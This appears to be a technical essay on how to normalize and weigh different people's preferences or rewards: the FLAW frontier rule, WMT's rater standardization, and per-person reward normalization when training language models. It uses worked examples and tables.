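Gonczarowski and Segev apply FLAW to random serial dictatorship, a common way to allocate things like student rooms and school places without money. This method puts people in a random order, and each in turn takes their favorite remaining object. Nobody can gain by lying about their ranking, but the method ignores how strongly people prefer one object to another.

Any method that uses only rankings can do badly for this reason. Suppose ten people all rank ten rooms in the same order. The first person cares only about getting the best room, the second is almost equally happy with either of the best two, and so on. A method that uses only these rankings and treats people alike must allocate the rooms at random, which gives a total normalized welfare of about 5. Giving each person the worst room they are still happy with gives about 9, so the loss is about 0.4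 per person. With n people, it is about 1/2 − 1/n per person, which approaches 0.5 as the group grows.

Gonczarowski and Segev also prove that random serial dictatorship never has an average loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. The lower bound of 0.5 for any method based on rankings is about 72% of this, so no such method can have a worst-case loss more than 28% below that of random serial dictatorship. The 72% compares bounds on loss, not shares of the possible welfare. A method with a 28% lower worst-case loss may not exist, since the gap may only reflect how loose the two bounds are. They leave tightening the bounds as an open problem.

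The two methods may do worst in different allocation problems, so comparing their worst cases requires a measure that means the same thing in every problem. A ranking of outcomes within each problem would not be enough.

Computing the frontier ranges is feasible in this setting because each range requires only the worst object that a person could receive in an undominated allocation. Finding every such object is intractable. Gonczarowski and Segev start with the person's least favorite object and work upward, checking each time whether everyone else could receive an object they like better than that one. The first object that passes this test is the bottom of the person's scale. For example, if Ana's least favorite room is Ben's favorite, it fails the test and doesn't affect her range.

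### An outcome that one person likes best

Suppose the reference set contains A, B and a new response, E, which is worth −8 to Ana and 4 to Ben. E is Ben's favorite, so it is on the frontier even though Ana dislikes it as much as she disliked C. Ana's range becomes 10 and Ben's becomes 4. The normalized totals are 1 for A, 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 for B, and 1 for E.

| Added to A and B | Result with ranges over the whole set | Result with ranges over the frontier |
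|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tie | Tie |
| C | B wins, 1.8 to 1 | Tie |
| D | A wins, 1.8 to 1 | Tie |
| E | B wins, 1.55 to 1 | B wins, 1.55 to 1 |

Whether E is in the reference set determines whether A or B is chosen, though E itself is not chosen. E is on the frontier because it would win if a unit of Ben's reward counted more than eight times as much as a unit of Ana's. But normalizing over a reference set that includes E makes a unit of Ben's reward count only 2.5 times as much, so E cannot win.

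A tiny change in preferences can also cause a large change in the rule's scores. If Ben's reward for E is exactly 3, the same as for B, then E is off the frontier and A and B tie. If his reward for E is 3.01, Ana's range jumps from 2 to 10 and B wins by 1.80 to 1. Ordinary range normalization avoids this jump here because E is in the reference set in both cases.

This gives Ben a new way to manipulate the result. If his true reward for E is 2.9, he can report 3.01 and turn a tie into a win for B, without any risk that E is chosen. Under ordinary range normalization, Ana could gain by understating how much she disliked a response. The frontier rule also lets Ben gain by overstating his reward for a response that she hates. Gonczarowski and Segev intend FLAW for measuring welfare and discussing policy, where people may not be reporting their preferences strategically, but developers who collect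 ratings from people could not rely on that.

### What dominated outcomes can reveal

Peitler and Schlag use a different test for which alternatives matter. In their 2023 drafts, they call an alternative comparable if each person's value for it lies within the range of their values for the others. The context of a decision is what remains relevant once comparable alternatives are disregarded. Relative to A and B, none of C, D and E is comparable, because each is worse than both A and B for Ana or for Ben. All three can therefore affect the weights, whereas the frontier rule excludes C and D.

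The disagreement matters in bargaining. In this invented example, a worker and an employer can agree on a low wage, agree on a high wage, or fail to reach a deal.

| | No deal | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's utility | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Employer's utility | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If we normalize over all three outcomes, the low wage scores 1.71 and the high wage 1.40, because the worker gets most of the possible benefit from having the job at all, while the employer loses a lot by paying more. Both do worse with no deal, so that outcome is off the frontier, and the two wages tie under the frontier rule.

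Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over the available options when outside options matter, and give bargaining as their example. Gonczarowski and Segev describe the frontier as an alternative to the usual practice of comparing agreements with what happens if talks fail. Leaving out the outcome of failed talks loses useful evidence if normalization is meant to estimate how strongly people feel, but is easier to justify if the aim is to divide influence over the possible agreements.

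The frontier rule looks more fragile in the kindergarten example. In each added outcome, one of the four healthy children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. These outcomes are on the frontier because some children get one more toy than they would if the sick child were saved. They widen the four children's ranges, so the rule saves the sick child. If the others got only 1,000 toys, saving the sick child would be at least as good for everyone and better for the child who would otherwise die. The added outcomes would then no longer count, and the rule would let the sick child die by a vote of 4 to 1. One toy should not make that much difference to how bad we think death is.

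Peitler and Schlag's test keeps these outcomes in either case, if they are in the set the planner normalizes over. The planner must still choose whether to normalize over the available options or all possible ones. Peitler and Schlag advise using all possible alternatives when a comparison needs to be put in perspective, but the planner has to judge when it does.

### Estimating the frontier for a language model

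Nobody can list the frontier over all the texts a language model could write. Using only the frontier would exclude gibberish, because there is some ordinary answer that everyone prefers to it, and this would solve one problem with normalizing over every conceivable text. But developers would still have to find each person's best text and worst undominated text using estimated rewards.

Engineers face a similar problem when they optimize several objectives, such as cost and speed. They often normalize each objective by its best and worst values on the frontier, which they usually have to estimate from the solutions found so far. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, study algorithms that search for solutions near a target chosen by the user. They find that poor estimates of these values make it hard to locate the right part of the frontier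 after normalization, even when the objectives started on the same scale. Because these algorithms search near the target, they may find few solutions at the extremes. A language model trained to produce good compromises might likewise rarely generate Ana's favorite response or the response that Ben loves and she hates.

One possible approach is to consider only models that stay fairly close to an existing one. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study training that maximizes a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from a base model. They derive a formula for how much another reward, r′, would change under the best possible training:

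change in r′ = covariance of r′ and exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)]

The formula takes the covariance and the average, E, over the base model's responses to a prompt, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Developers can estimate the change from samples of these responses without training a model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the formula to study what happens when r is an imperfect estimate of r′. If r is instead Ben's reward and r′ is Ana's, the formula estimates how Ana would fare under a model trained for Ben. Subtracting this estimate from how she would fare under a model trained for her gives a version of her frontier range. With three or more people this shortcut can fail, because a compromise between two other people may be worse for Ana than either one's favorite.

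Suppose the base model produces E 10% of the time and otherwise produces A and B equally often. With λ = 1, Ana's range is 4.6 and Ben's is 2.9, so B wins easily. If the model produces E only 0.1% of the time, the ranges are 1.7 and 2.5, and A and B almost tie. Lowering λ to 0.1 lets training move the model much further, and Ana's range is then 9.8 even at this lower frequency. So the penalty helps determine how much E counts. When E is that rare, a hundred samples would also miss it about 90% of the time, and the developers would then underestimate Ana's range.

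Weakening the penalty makes it possible to reach the ends of the frontier, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that it also makes errors in the learned rewards more harmful. A reward model is most likely to mistake a bad response for somebody's favorite at those ends. One such mistake about Ben's preferences could greatly reduce Ana's weight, as in the example of E.

Adding people makes the frontier less selective. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, generated random optimization problems and counted the solutions that no other single solution dominated. These made up less than 5% of solutions with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove a related result for points with independent random coordinates. If each coordinate is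 one person's reward, their result implies that among 1,000 responses rated by 20 people, only about one would be dominated on average. With a million responses, 40 people would be enough to keep that average at about one.

Real people's preferences are more alike than this. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance becomes more common when objectives are positively correlated, and allowing lotteries would remove more responses from the frontier. But a response that somebody likes best stays on the frontier however much everyone else agrees. If one user in a million prefers a vile text to everything else, the users who most dread that text lose influence over which ordinary answers the model gives.

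## Translation contests: standardizing each rater over the items they saw

Developers who cannot list every possible text can instead normalize each person's scores over the texts that person rated. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, ranked translation systems this way for several years. Research groups enter systems that all translate the same texts, and people judge the translations.

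Until 2016, WMT based its official ranking on raters who ordered five translations of the same text. A system could lose places because it often appeared next to a human translation, or gain them because it appeared next to poor competitors. In 2017, WMT switched to scores from 0 to 100, which the organizers intended as absolute judgments. Some raters are harsher than others, so the organizers applied variance normalization to each rater's scores, using everything that rater had scored as the reference set. They then averaged the resulting standard scores for each system.

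Knowles (2021) explains in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that, besides the competing translations, that set could include human translations and "bad references", which the organizers made by replacing parts of a human translation at random to catch careless raters. The organizers left the bad references out of the final averages but used them to calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation. On one of the platforms, the data identified tasks instead of raters, so each mean and standard deviation came from a single task of about 100 segments, usually sentences.

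Unlike Ana and Ben, who wanted different things, WMT's raters are supposed to estimate the same thing. Knowles points out that standardizing assumes each translation has some underlying quality on which raters roughly agree.

### How one bad system changes a rater's weight

Suppose Ana and Ben now work as raters. Both score systems P and Q, and they disagree by the same amount. The table shows what happens if Ben's task also includes R, a very poor system. (The standard deviations use WMT's formula, which divides by the number of scores minus one.)

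| | P | Q | R | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardized gap between P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | – | 70 | 14.1 | 1.41 in favor of P |
| Ben without R | 60 | 80 | – | 70 | 14.1 | 1.41 in favor of Q |
| Ben with R | 60 | 80 | 10 | 50 | 36.1 | 0.55 in favor of Q |

P and Q tie without R, but adding R to Ben's task makes his preference for Q count less than half as much as Ana's preference for P, so P wins by 0.49 to 0.06. Ben loses influence for the same reason people did when Arrow's z was in the reference set, but this time the cause is the items he was given, not his opinions. Ana might have scored R just as low if it had been in her task.

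Ben's mean also falls, from 70 to 50, which does no harm here, as in the earlier examples. But WMT's raters score different translations, so a lower mean helps only the systems in that rater's task. In Knowles's example, each task has four scores, and a score of 50 is standardized to 0 if the task's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75. It becomes 0.39 if they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. A system's standardized score therefore rises if its task includes a bad reference and falls if it includes a good human translation.

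### How raters use the scale and what they are shown

A rater's scores may be spread out because the rater uses the scale boldly, or because the translations in the task really differ a lot. A simple model separates the two. Suppose a translation of quality q gets the score

x = a + b × q

where a is higher for lenient raters and b is higher for raters who use more of the scale. The standard score is then

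(q − mean quality of the rater's items) / (standard deviation of the quality of the rater's items)

Standardizing removes a and b, but it also makes each translation's score depend on the others in the task. If a rater sees only excellent translations, standardizing stretches the tiny differences between them to the same spread as another rater's differences between excellent and terrible ones.

When two raters have scored different translations and one has a higher mean, the scores alone cannot show whether that rater was more lenient or had better translations. Knowles notes that the rater with the lower mean could even be the more lenient of the two.

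If all raters score the same items, the mean and standard deviation of quality are the same for each rater, and under this model their standard scores are fully comparable. Random assignment achieves this only approximately. With 70 segments drawn independently, the mean quality of a rater's items typically differs from the overall mean by about 0.12 standard deviations, and their standard deviation typically differs from the overall one by about 9%. If the 70 segments instead come from seven documents of ten segments each, and a system translates all of a document about equally well, there are only seven independent draws, and the typical errors rise to about 0.38 standard deviations for the mean and about 25% for the standard deviation.

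In 2019, WMT changed how it assigned translations to raters. Previously, each task of 100 translations had included the same proportion from every system. The organizers knew that raters adjust their use of the scale to the general quality they see, and they expected this design to average out the effect. To let raters judge sentences in context, they then began building tasks of up to 70 segments from whole documents, each translated by one system. Many language pairs had ten or more systems, and documents were often longer than ten segments, so a task often couldn't include every system.

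### Removing the best and worst systems

Knowles tested how much this mattered by recalculating WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020. She used 21 rankings based on separately sampled sentences and 25 based on whole documents, each for one language pair in one year. In her simulations, she removed some translations as though nobody had rated them, standardized the remaining scores again, and checked whether the other systems changed places. She also checked whether the clusters changed. WMT divides systems into clusters when a statistical test finds a significant difference between them.

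| What Knowles removed | Order changed, sentences | Order changed, documents | Clusters changed, sentences | Clusters changed, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

With plain averages of the raw scores, removing one system could not change the order of the others, so the changes in order come entirely from standardizing.

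Removing translations also leaves less data, which could make the rankings less stable. Knowles therefore ran another simulation that kept the human translations but divided their scores by 1.25, 1.5, 2, 4 or 10. Dividing by 10 gives some of the best translations some of the worst scores. The document rankings again changed more often, and larger divisors also changed more of the sentence rankings. Raising the scores of poor systems had a similar effect.

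Knowles's most dramatic example is the 2020 English–German ranking, where the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT were originally in the same cluster, with AFRL slightly ahead. Knowles divided the human translations' scores by various amounts and left the raters' scores for both systems unchanged. Dividing by 1.25 or 1.5 made AFRL significantly better, dividing by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better, and dividing by 4 or 10 put the two back in the same cluster with PROMT_NMT ahead. Knowles picked this case because it was extreme, and it was unusual in having several human translations. But the 2020 Chinese–English ranking, which had nearly twice as many ratings per system, was also affected. WMT had found VolcTrans significantly better than every other system there, and that result stopped holding as Knowles lowered the human translations' scores.

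Most of the changes were much smaller. Knowles counted a ranking as changed even if only two close systems had switched places, and she says many of the changes were like this. The sentence and document rankings cover different languages and years, so sampling may not explain the whole difference between them. The simulations also keep the remaining raw scores fixed, although raters might have scored those translations differently if they had never seen the ones Knowles removed.

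The makeup of the tasks supports her explanation. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian evaluation, the systems MSRA-MASS-c and Online-A each appeared in 44 tasks. A human translation also appeared in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's tasks but only 19 of Online-A's, so MSRA-MASS-c was more often standardized against an excellent translation.

### Easy and hard documents

Documents also differ in difficulty. Knowles arranged the English–Lithuanian scores by document and system and found that most systems did well on some documents and badly on others, while the human translation scored well throughout. Not every system was rated on every document, so a system could rank lower than an equally good competitor because it was rated on harder documents.

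Standardizing a rater's scores cannot correct for differences in difficulty among the documents they saw, because a low score for a hard document looks the same as a low score for a bad system. Subtracting the rater's mean compensates for difficulty when all of their documents are hard, but when only one is hard, its low score counts against the system that translated it. A similar problem arises with reward models when some prompts are harder than others.

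### Giving everyone the same items

Knowles suggests several remedies, the simplest of which is to score all systems on the same documents. This makes the comparison fairer, but raters can still get different mixtures of systems. A stricter design would give each rater every system's translation of the same document, but tasks would then be long or cover few documents, and raters might tire of reading near-identical translations. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studies how the assignment of raters affects whether a repeated evaluation gives the same ranking, and its proposal is consistent with Knowles's advice.

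Another option is to have every rater complete the same calibration task. The organizers would calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from that task alone, then use them to standardize the rater's other scores. In the example, R could then affect Ben's weight only if it was in the calibration task, in which case Ana would score it too. Knowles warns that raters may use the scale differently in later tasks if the mixture of translations differs.

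Sharing items removes the differences that come from assignment, but the result still depends on R. If Ana also scores R and gives it 10, her spread equals Ben's and the tie returns. If she gives it 40, her standard deviation is 20, her preference for P counts for 1 against Ben's 0.55, and P wins. She may think more highly of R than Ben does, which would be a poor reason to give her more influence over the choice between P and Q, or she may avoid very low scores.

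### What WMT does now

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that raters in WMT's official 2025 evaluation marked the errors in each translation as minor or major and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The organizers averaged these scores by system without standardizing them by rater. For two language pairs, they instead calculated scores from the number, type and severity of the errors. Some researchers outside WMT's official evaluation still standardize. For example, *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports both raw and standardized averages.

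Plain averages stop R from changing Ben's weight, but they give more influence to raters who use more of the scale and penalize systems whose translations go to harsh raters more often. The 2025 evaluation partly protected against this by including translations from several systems in each task and having two raters score every segment. Each rater also completed a fixed control task, which could serve as the calibration task that Knowles proposed. Kocmi and colleagues say the control task makes it possible to model raters' bias and reliability.

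Raters differed not only in how they used the scale but also in which translations they thought were better. On the control tasks, the average correlation between raters was 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, which had three raters, but only 0.28 for English–Japanese, which had 40. Standardizing each rater's scores doesn't change the correlation between two raters on the same items, so it would not have reduced the disagreement among the English–Japanese raters.

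WMT still normalizes the automatic metric scores it combines to choose which systems people will rate. Kocmi and colleagues reject range normalization because one terrible system can squeeze all the others together near the top, which reduces the metric's influence on how they compare. They divide instead by the distance from the 25th percentile to the best score. Suppose four systems score 84, 86, 88 and 90 on some metric. Adding a fifth with a score of 10 increases the range from 6 to 80, but increases the distance they use only from 4.5 to 6.

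For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that people would rate all the systems, seeing several translations at once, and that weaker systems would gradually appear less often. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Contrastive ESA*, which they designed so that organizers can rank systems by average raw scores without correcting them afterward. To help raters use the scale more consistently, they describe what the scores mean. For example, a translation scoring 20 or below is unusable without complete retranslation, and one scoring 85 or above is complete and perfectly natural. These descriptions give all raters the same fixed ends for the scale, which voters in Hillinger's range voting had to imagine for themselves.

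In a small test with four systems, the new scale and instructions reduced the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation from 15.9 to 13.4 points. In a larger test with ten sets of English–Japanese translations, showing three translations at once instead of one reduced this difference from 20.0 to 17.0 points and cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds.

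Even if nobody standardizes the scores, the other translations on the screen can influence them. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one was next to it. They consider this negligible because it is smaller than the differences between systems and because they choose at random which translations appear together. But when raters saw one translation at a time, the top two systems were only 0.3 points apart, so the randomization has to work well for systems that close.

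## Reward models standardized over prompts and a sampling policy

WMT's raters scored different translations because nobody could read them all. A reward model can score any response to any prompt, so developers who have a separate reward model for each person can standardize them all over the same responses. They still have to choose which responses to use. The usual recipe is to take a set of prompts, have a language model answer them, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for those answers. The reference measure then gives each pair of a prompt x and a response y the probability

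(frequency of x) × (probability that the model answers x with y)

The first factor is the prompt distribution, and the model in the second is the sampling policy.

Researchers developed this method for a single reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons. When each person has a separate reward function, the choice of prompts and sampling policy can give one person more influence than another, which cannot happen with a single shared function.

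### Rescaling a single reward, from 2017 to 2026

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They usually fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the same comparisons. They normalized each model's rewards separately, because the comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the scale of the rewards, and then averaged them. They chose a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, and noted that adjusting other training settings would have had the same effect.

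The arithmetic is the same as for normalizing and adding three people's rewards, but giving one model too much weight does less harm because all three models estimate the same reward function. It only makes the average a little noisier.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to GPT-2, an early language model. People picked the best of four responses, and the researchers normalized the resulting reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset's prompts and the starting model's responses to them. They did this to keep the reward's scale consistent during training. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, restarting its last layer from random values each time, so the scale could otherwise have changed at every retraining.

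The scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward, developers could therefore tune λ instead of normalizing.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI only added a constant to InstructGPT's reward so that responses written by its labelers scored 0 on average, and did not rescale it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives a formula that also rescales the reward to make training more stable, using the mean and standard deviation of a batch of responses from the current model.

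Lambert (2026) writes that best practices for training reward models are not strongly established and depend on the application. Recent published recipes still deal with a single reward, and several only center it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises subtracting the average reward of the current model's responses to the same prompt. It also mentions a setting in TRL, a popular training library, that penalizes a reward model if its mean reward is not zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. GRPO, another common method, rescales rewards over a few responses to one prompt.

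| Reference set | Subtracts a mean | Divides by a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's responses to the dataset's prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Labelers' own responses | Yes | No |
| A batch of the current model's responses | Yes | Yes |
| Current model's responses to the same prompt | Yes | No |

Only the methods that divide the rewards could change how much each person counts. InstructGPT's step doesn't divide, so if developers applied it to Ana's and Ben's rewards separately, both would keep whatever weights they had under their raw rewards.

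With a single pooled reward, even dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change anyone's relative influence. That influence already depends on how many comparisons each person supplied and how consistently they chose, and the division rescales the whole reward by one number. When each person has a separate reward, the division uses a different number for each person, so it can change their relative influence.

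### How often the model produces a bad response

Suppose the sampling policy answers a prompt with A, B or C. Ana's rewards for these are again 2, 0 and −8, and Ben's are 0, 3 and 1. A and B are equally likely, and the frequency of C varies.

| Frequency of C | Ana's standard deviation | Ben's standard deviation | Ana's normalized preference for A over B | Ben's normalized preference for B over A |
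|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 2.86 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 2.10 |

A and B tie if the model never produces C. If it produces C once in ten responses, Ben's preference counts three times as much as Ana's, and B wins.

The general formula shows how rare a response can be and still matter. If a response has probability p and its reward is a distance d from the average of the others, then

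variance = (1 − p) × (variance of the others) + p(1 − p)d²

For Ana, the variance of the others is 1 and d is 9, so C doubles her variance if it makes up about 1.3% of responses. If C were ten times as far from the average, it would double her variance by appearing once in 8,000 responses.

With range normalization, Ana's preference counts a fifth as much as Ben's as long as C is in the set, whether C is common or turns up once in a billion responses. Variance computed under a sampling policy has the advantage of taking into account how often C appears. A decent language model almost never answers an ordinary question with gibberish, so gibberish has almost no effect on the weights, and nobody has to list texts to exclude.

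The disadvantage is that the model's faults reduce the weight given to the people who mind them most. Training is supposed to fix these faults, which raises the question of when to calculate the weights.

Ziegler and colleagues' procedure uses the starting model's responses. If developers applied it to each person, and the starting model produced C 10% of the time, Ana would keep her low weight long after training had eliminated C. If they instead recalculated the weights from the current model's responses, her weight would recover as C disappeared, and A and B would end up tied. But early training would already have moved the model towards B, and only the penalty for diverging from the starting model would move it back.

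Recalculating from small batches also makes Ana's influence vary by chance from one batch to the next. If C has a frequency of 1%, a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no C, in which case her normalized preference is about 2. The batch has an 18% chance of containing C twice, which lowers her normalized preference to about 1.25.

### Estimating how much someone dislikes a rare response

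These calculations take Ana's reward of −8 for C as given, but developers have to infer it from her comparisons, which provide the least information about the rewards that affect the variance most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose B over C 99.97% of the time. If her reward for C were −4, she would still choose B 98.2% of the time. A hundred comparisons that all favored B would be unsurprising if the reward were −8, and would still happen about one time in six if it were −4. Yet when C has a frequency of 10%, her normalized preference for A over B is 0.70 if her reward for C is −8 and 1.13 if it is −4.

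Assuming that some answers are careless makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ana would then choose B over C 95% of the time if her reward for C were −8 and 93% of the time if it were −4.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that about equally accurate reward models can disagree about a model's responses. For each of several tasks and model sizes, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds used for initial training and fine-tuning. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy on held-out data was at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training a language model on one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

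Eisenstein and colleagues studied how models exploit errors in a reward, not how to weigh people. But if reward models fitted to the same comparisons rank a model's responses differently, their rewards for those responses may also have different spreads, and Ana's weight could then depend on a random seed.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

One argument for using the current model's responses is that training compares the rewards of responses the model is likely to produce. If these rewards are all about the same, the model changes very little at each step. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using the variance of a reward over one model's responses to one prompt.

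Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance at the start)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance to one eighth doubles this minimum. This holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, because a model can rank responses correctly while giving them similar rewards.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They made five imperfect reward models by varying how many of the training comparisons came from the language model's own responses, and a perfectly accurate one that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between their rewards. Even after they put all the rewards on a common scale, the average reward variance over the starting model's responses ranged from 0.11 for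 the perfectly accurate model to 0.63.

After one pass through the prompts, improvement as measured by ArmoRM had a correlation of 0.83 with this variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The perfectly accurate reward model produced slower improvement than less accurate ones. The correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance, so their exact sizes mean little. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the language model eventually began to exploit errors in the inaccurate reward models.

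When developers add Ana's and Ben's rewards, each training step is the sum of the steps the two rewards would produce separately, apart from the penalty. A person whose rewards barely vary over the model's likely responses therefore has little effect on early training, even if they care a great deal about responses the model rarely gives. Dividing each person's rewards by their standard deviation over the current model's responses prevents this.

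But equal variance doesn't mean equal influence over disagreements. When C has a frequency of 10%, it accounts for 80% of Ana's variance, so early in training her rewards mostly serve to reduce C, which Ben also likes less than B. If training eliminates C and leaves A and B equally common, and the original weights are kept, the variance of Ana's normalized rewards falls from 1 to 0.12, while Ben's rises to 1.10.

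Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can depend on which language model is being trained, because the same reward can vary a lot over one model's responses and hardly at all over another's. They confirmed this with four publicly available reward models and several language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The right weights for people also depend on the language model. If developers calculate Ana's and Ben's weights on an old model that produces C 10% of the time and reuse them for a new model that never does, Ben's preference will count three times as much as Ana's, whereas weights calculated on samples from the new model would have made their preferences count equally.

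### A formula for linear rewards

In many reward models, the last step is linear. The network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called features, then multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. Several people's reward functions can share features and differ only in their coefficients, as in Park and colleagues' method.

Write f for the list of features of a response, m for their average over the reference measure, and b for one person's coefficients. The person's reward is b′f, meaning the sum of each coefficient times its feature. It differs from its mean by b′(f − m). Squaring this and averaging gives

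variance = average of b′(f − m)(f − m)′b = b′Sb

where S is the covariance matrix of the features, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The person's weight is therefore

w = 1 / √(b′Sb)

The weights depend on the prompts and the sampling policy only through S. Developers can estimate S once from a sample of responses and then calculate anyone's weight from that person's coefficients.

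The formula also shows which preferences gain weight. Suppose responses have two features, detail and length, each with a variance of 1. Longer responses tend to be more detailed, and the covariance between the features is 0.8. Ana wants detailed, long responses, so her coefficients are 1 and 1. Ben wants detailed but short responses, so his are 1 and −1.

| | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (detailed and long) | 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6 | 0.53 |
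| Ben (detailed and short) | 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4 | 1.58 |

Ben gets three times Ana's weight because the model rarely produces the combination he wants. Its responses are mostly long and detailed or short and sketchy, and he is nearly indifferent between those. Of two equally detailed responses, the shorter one scores higher. If training taught the model to vary detail and length independently, the covariance would fall to 0 and the two people would have equal weight.

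An alternative that ignores the sampling policy is to rescale each person's coefficients b so that their squares add up to 1. Ana and Ben would then both have a weight of 0.71. This agrees with variance normalization for everyone only if all the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The result also depends on how the network represents responses. Measuring response length in words instead of hundreds of words would change people's relative weights, whereas under variance normalization, S would change to compensate.

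### Unit-length vectors in *The Sign Estimator*

*The Sign Estimator* also uses vectors of length 1, but it averages people's coefficients and then rescales only the average. This rescaling doesn't change anyone's relative weight, because the length of the average doesn't affect which response the average favors. The aim is to recover the direction of the average from pooled comparisons.

The sign estimator selects the coefficients that correctly predict the most recorded choices, regardless of how confident each prediction is, whereas the usual method makes those choices as probable as possible. The proof that this works assumes that people's coefficients are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every person who favors a response more than average, another favors it correspondingly less. The majority on each pair therefore prefers the response that the average coefficients favor.

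The researchers tested it on 200 simulated people. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's survey answers and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities they worked out each simulated person's coefficients on 2,880 features.

| | Usual method | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 42° |
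| Pairs on which it disagrees with the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Same, with 12 times the variance between people | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Sorting people into two clusters and fitting a separate reward to each gave better results than the usual method. Three or five clusters did worse than two, perhaps because each cluster had less data. The sign estimator did better than all of these without using information about who made which comparison.

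The angles and disagreement rates suggest how much the sampling distribution matters. If the features of the two responses differed equally in all directions, an angle of 63° would cause disagreement on about 35% of pairs (63 out of 180). The actual rate is 11.6%, so the responses must differ mostly in directions where the two sets of coefficients agree. On data like these, scaling everyone's coefficients to length 1 could produce very different weights from scaling everyone's rewards to variance 1.

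The "true average" in this experiment also depends on a choice of scale. The coefficients come from choice probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, so a simulated person with more decisive preferences has larger coefficients and counts for more in the average. Developers who wanted to give everyone equal variance instead would need to know who made each comparison, so they could not use the sign estimator on pooled data. The estimator also relies on the symmetry assumption. In the earlier example, three people's pooled choices split evenly although one response had the higher total reward, so the sign estimator could not identify that response from those choices.

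### Differences between prompts

So far, the examples have had only one prompt. With many prompts, a person's variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' average rewards

People nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, and we can't learn anything about the second part from those comparisons. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely responses.

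| | Rewards for prompt 1 | Rewards for prompt 2 | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding 10 to prompt 2 | −1, 1 | 9, 11 | 1 | 25 | 26 |

Both sets of rewards predict the same choices, but the offset raises the standard deviation from 1 to 5.1, which reduces the person's weight by about 80%. If Ana's reward model had this offset and Ben's didn't, Ben would win every disagreement in which Ana's raw preference was less than about five times as strong as his. No comparison by either of them could reveal the problem. Depending on the offset, the share of variance between prompts can be anything from 0 to just below 100%.

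Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this freedom causes trouble when combining several reward models. For example, taking the lowest of several models' scores makes no sense if one model's rewards for a prompt are all 100 higher than the others', because the lowest score will never come from that model. A plain average avoids the problem, since an offset raises the average score of every response to the prompt equally. Standardizing each model over prompts before averaging makes the offsets matter again, because they then affect each model's weight in the average.

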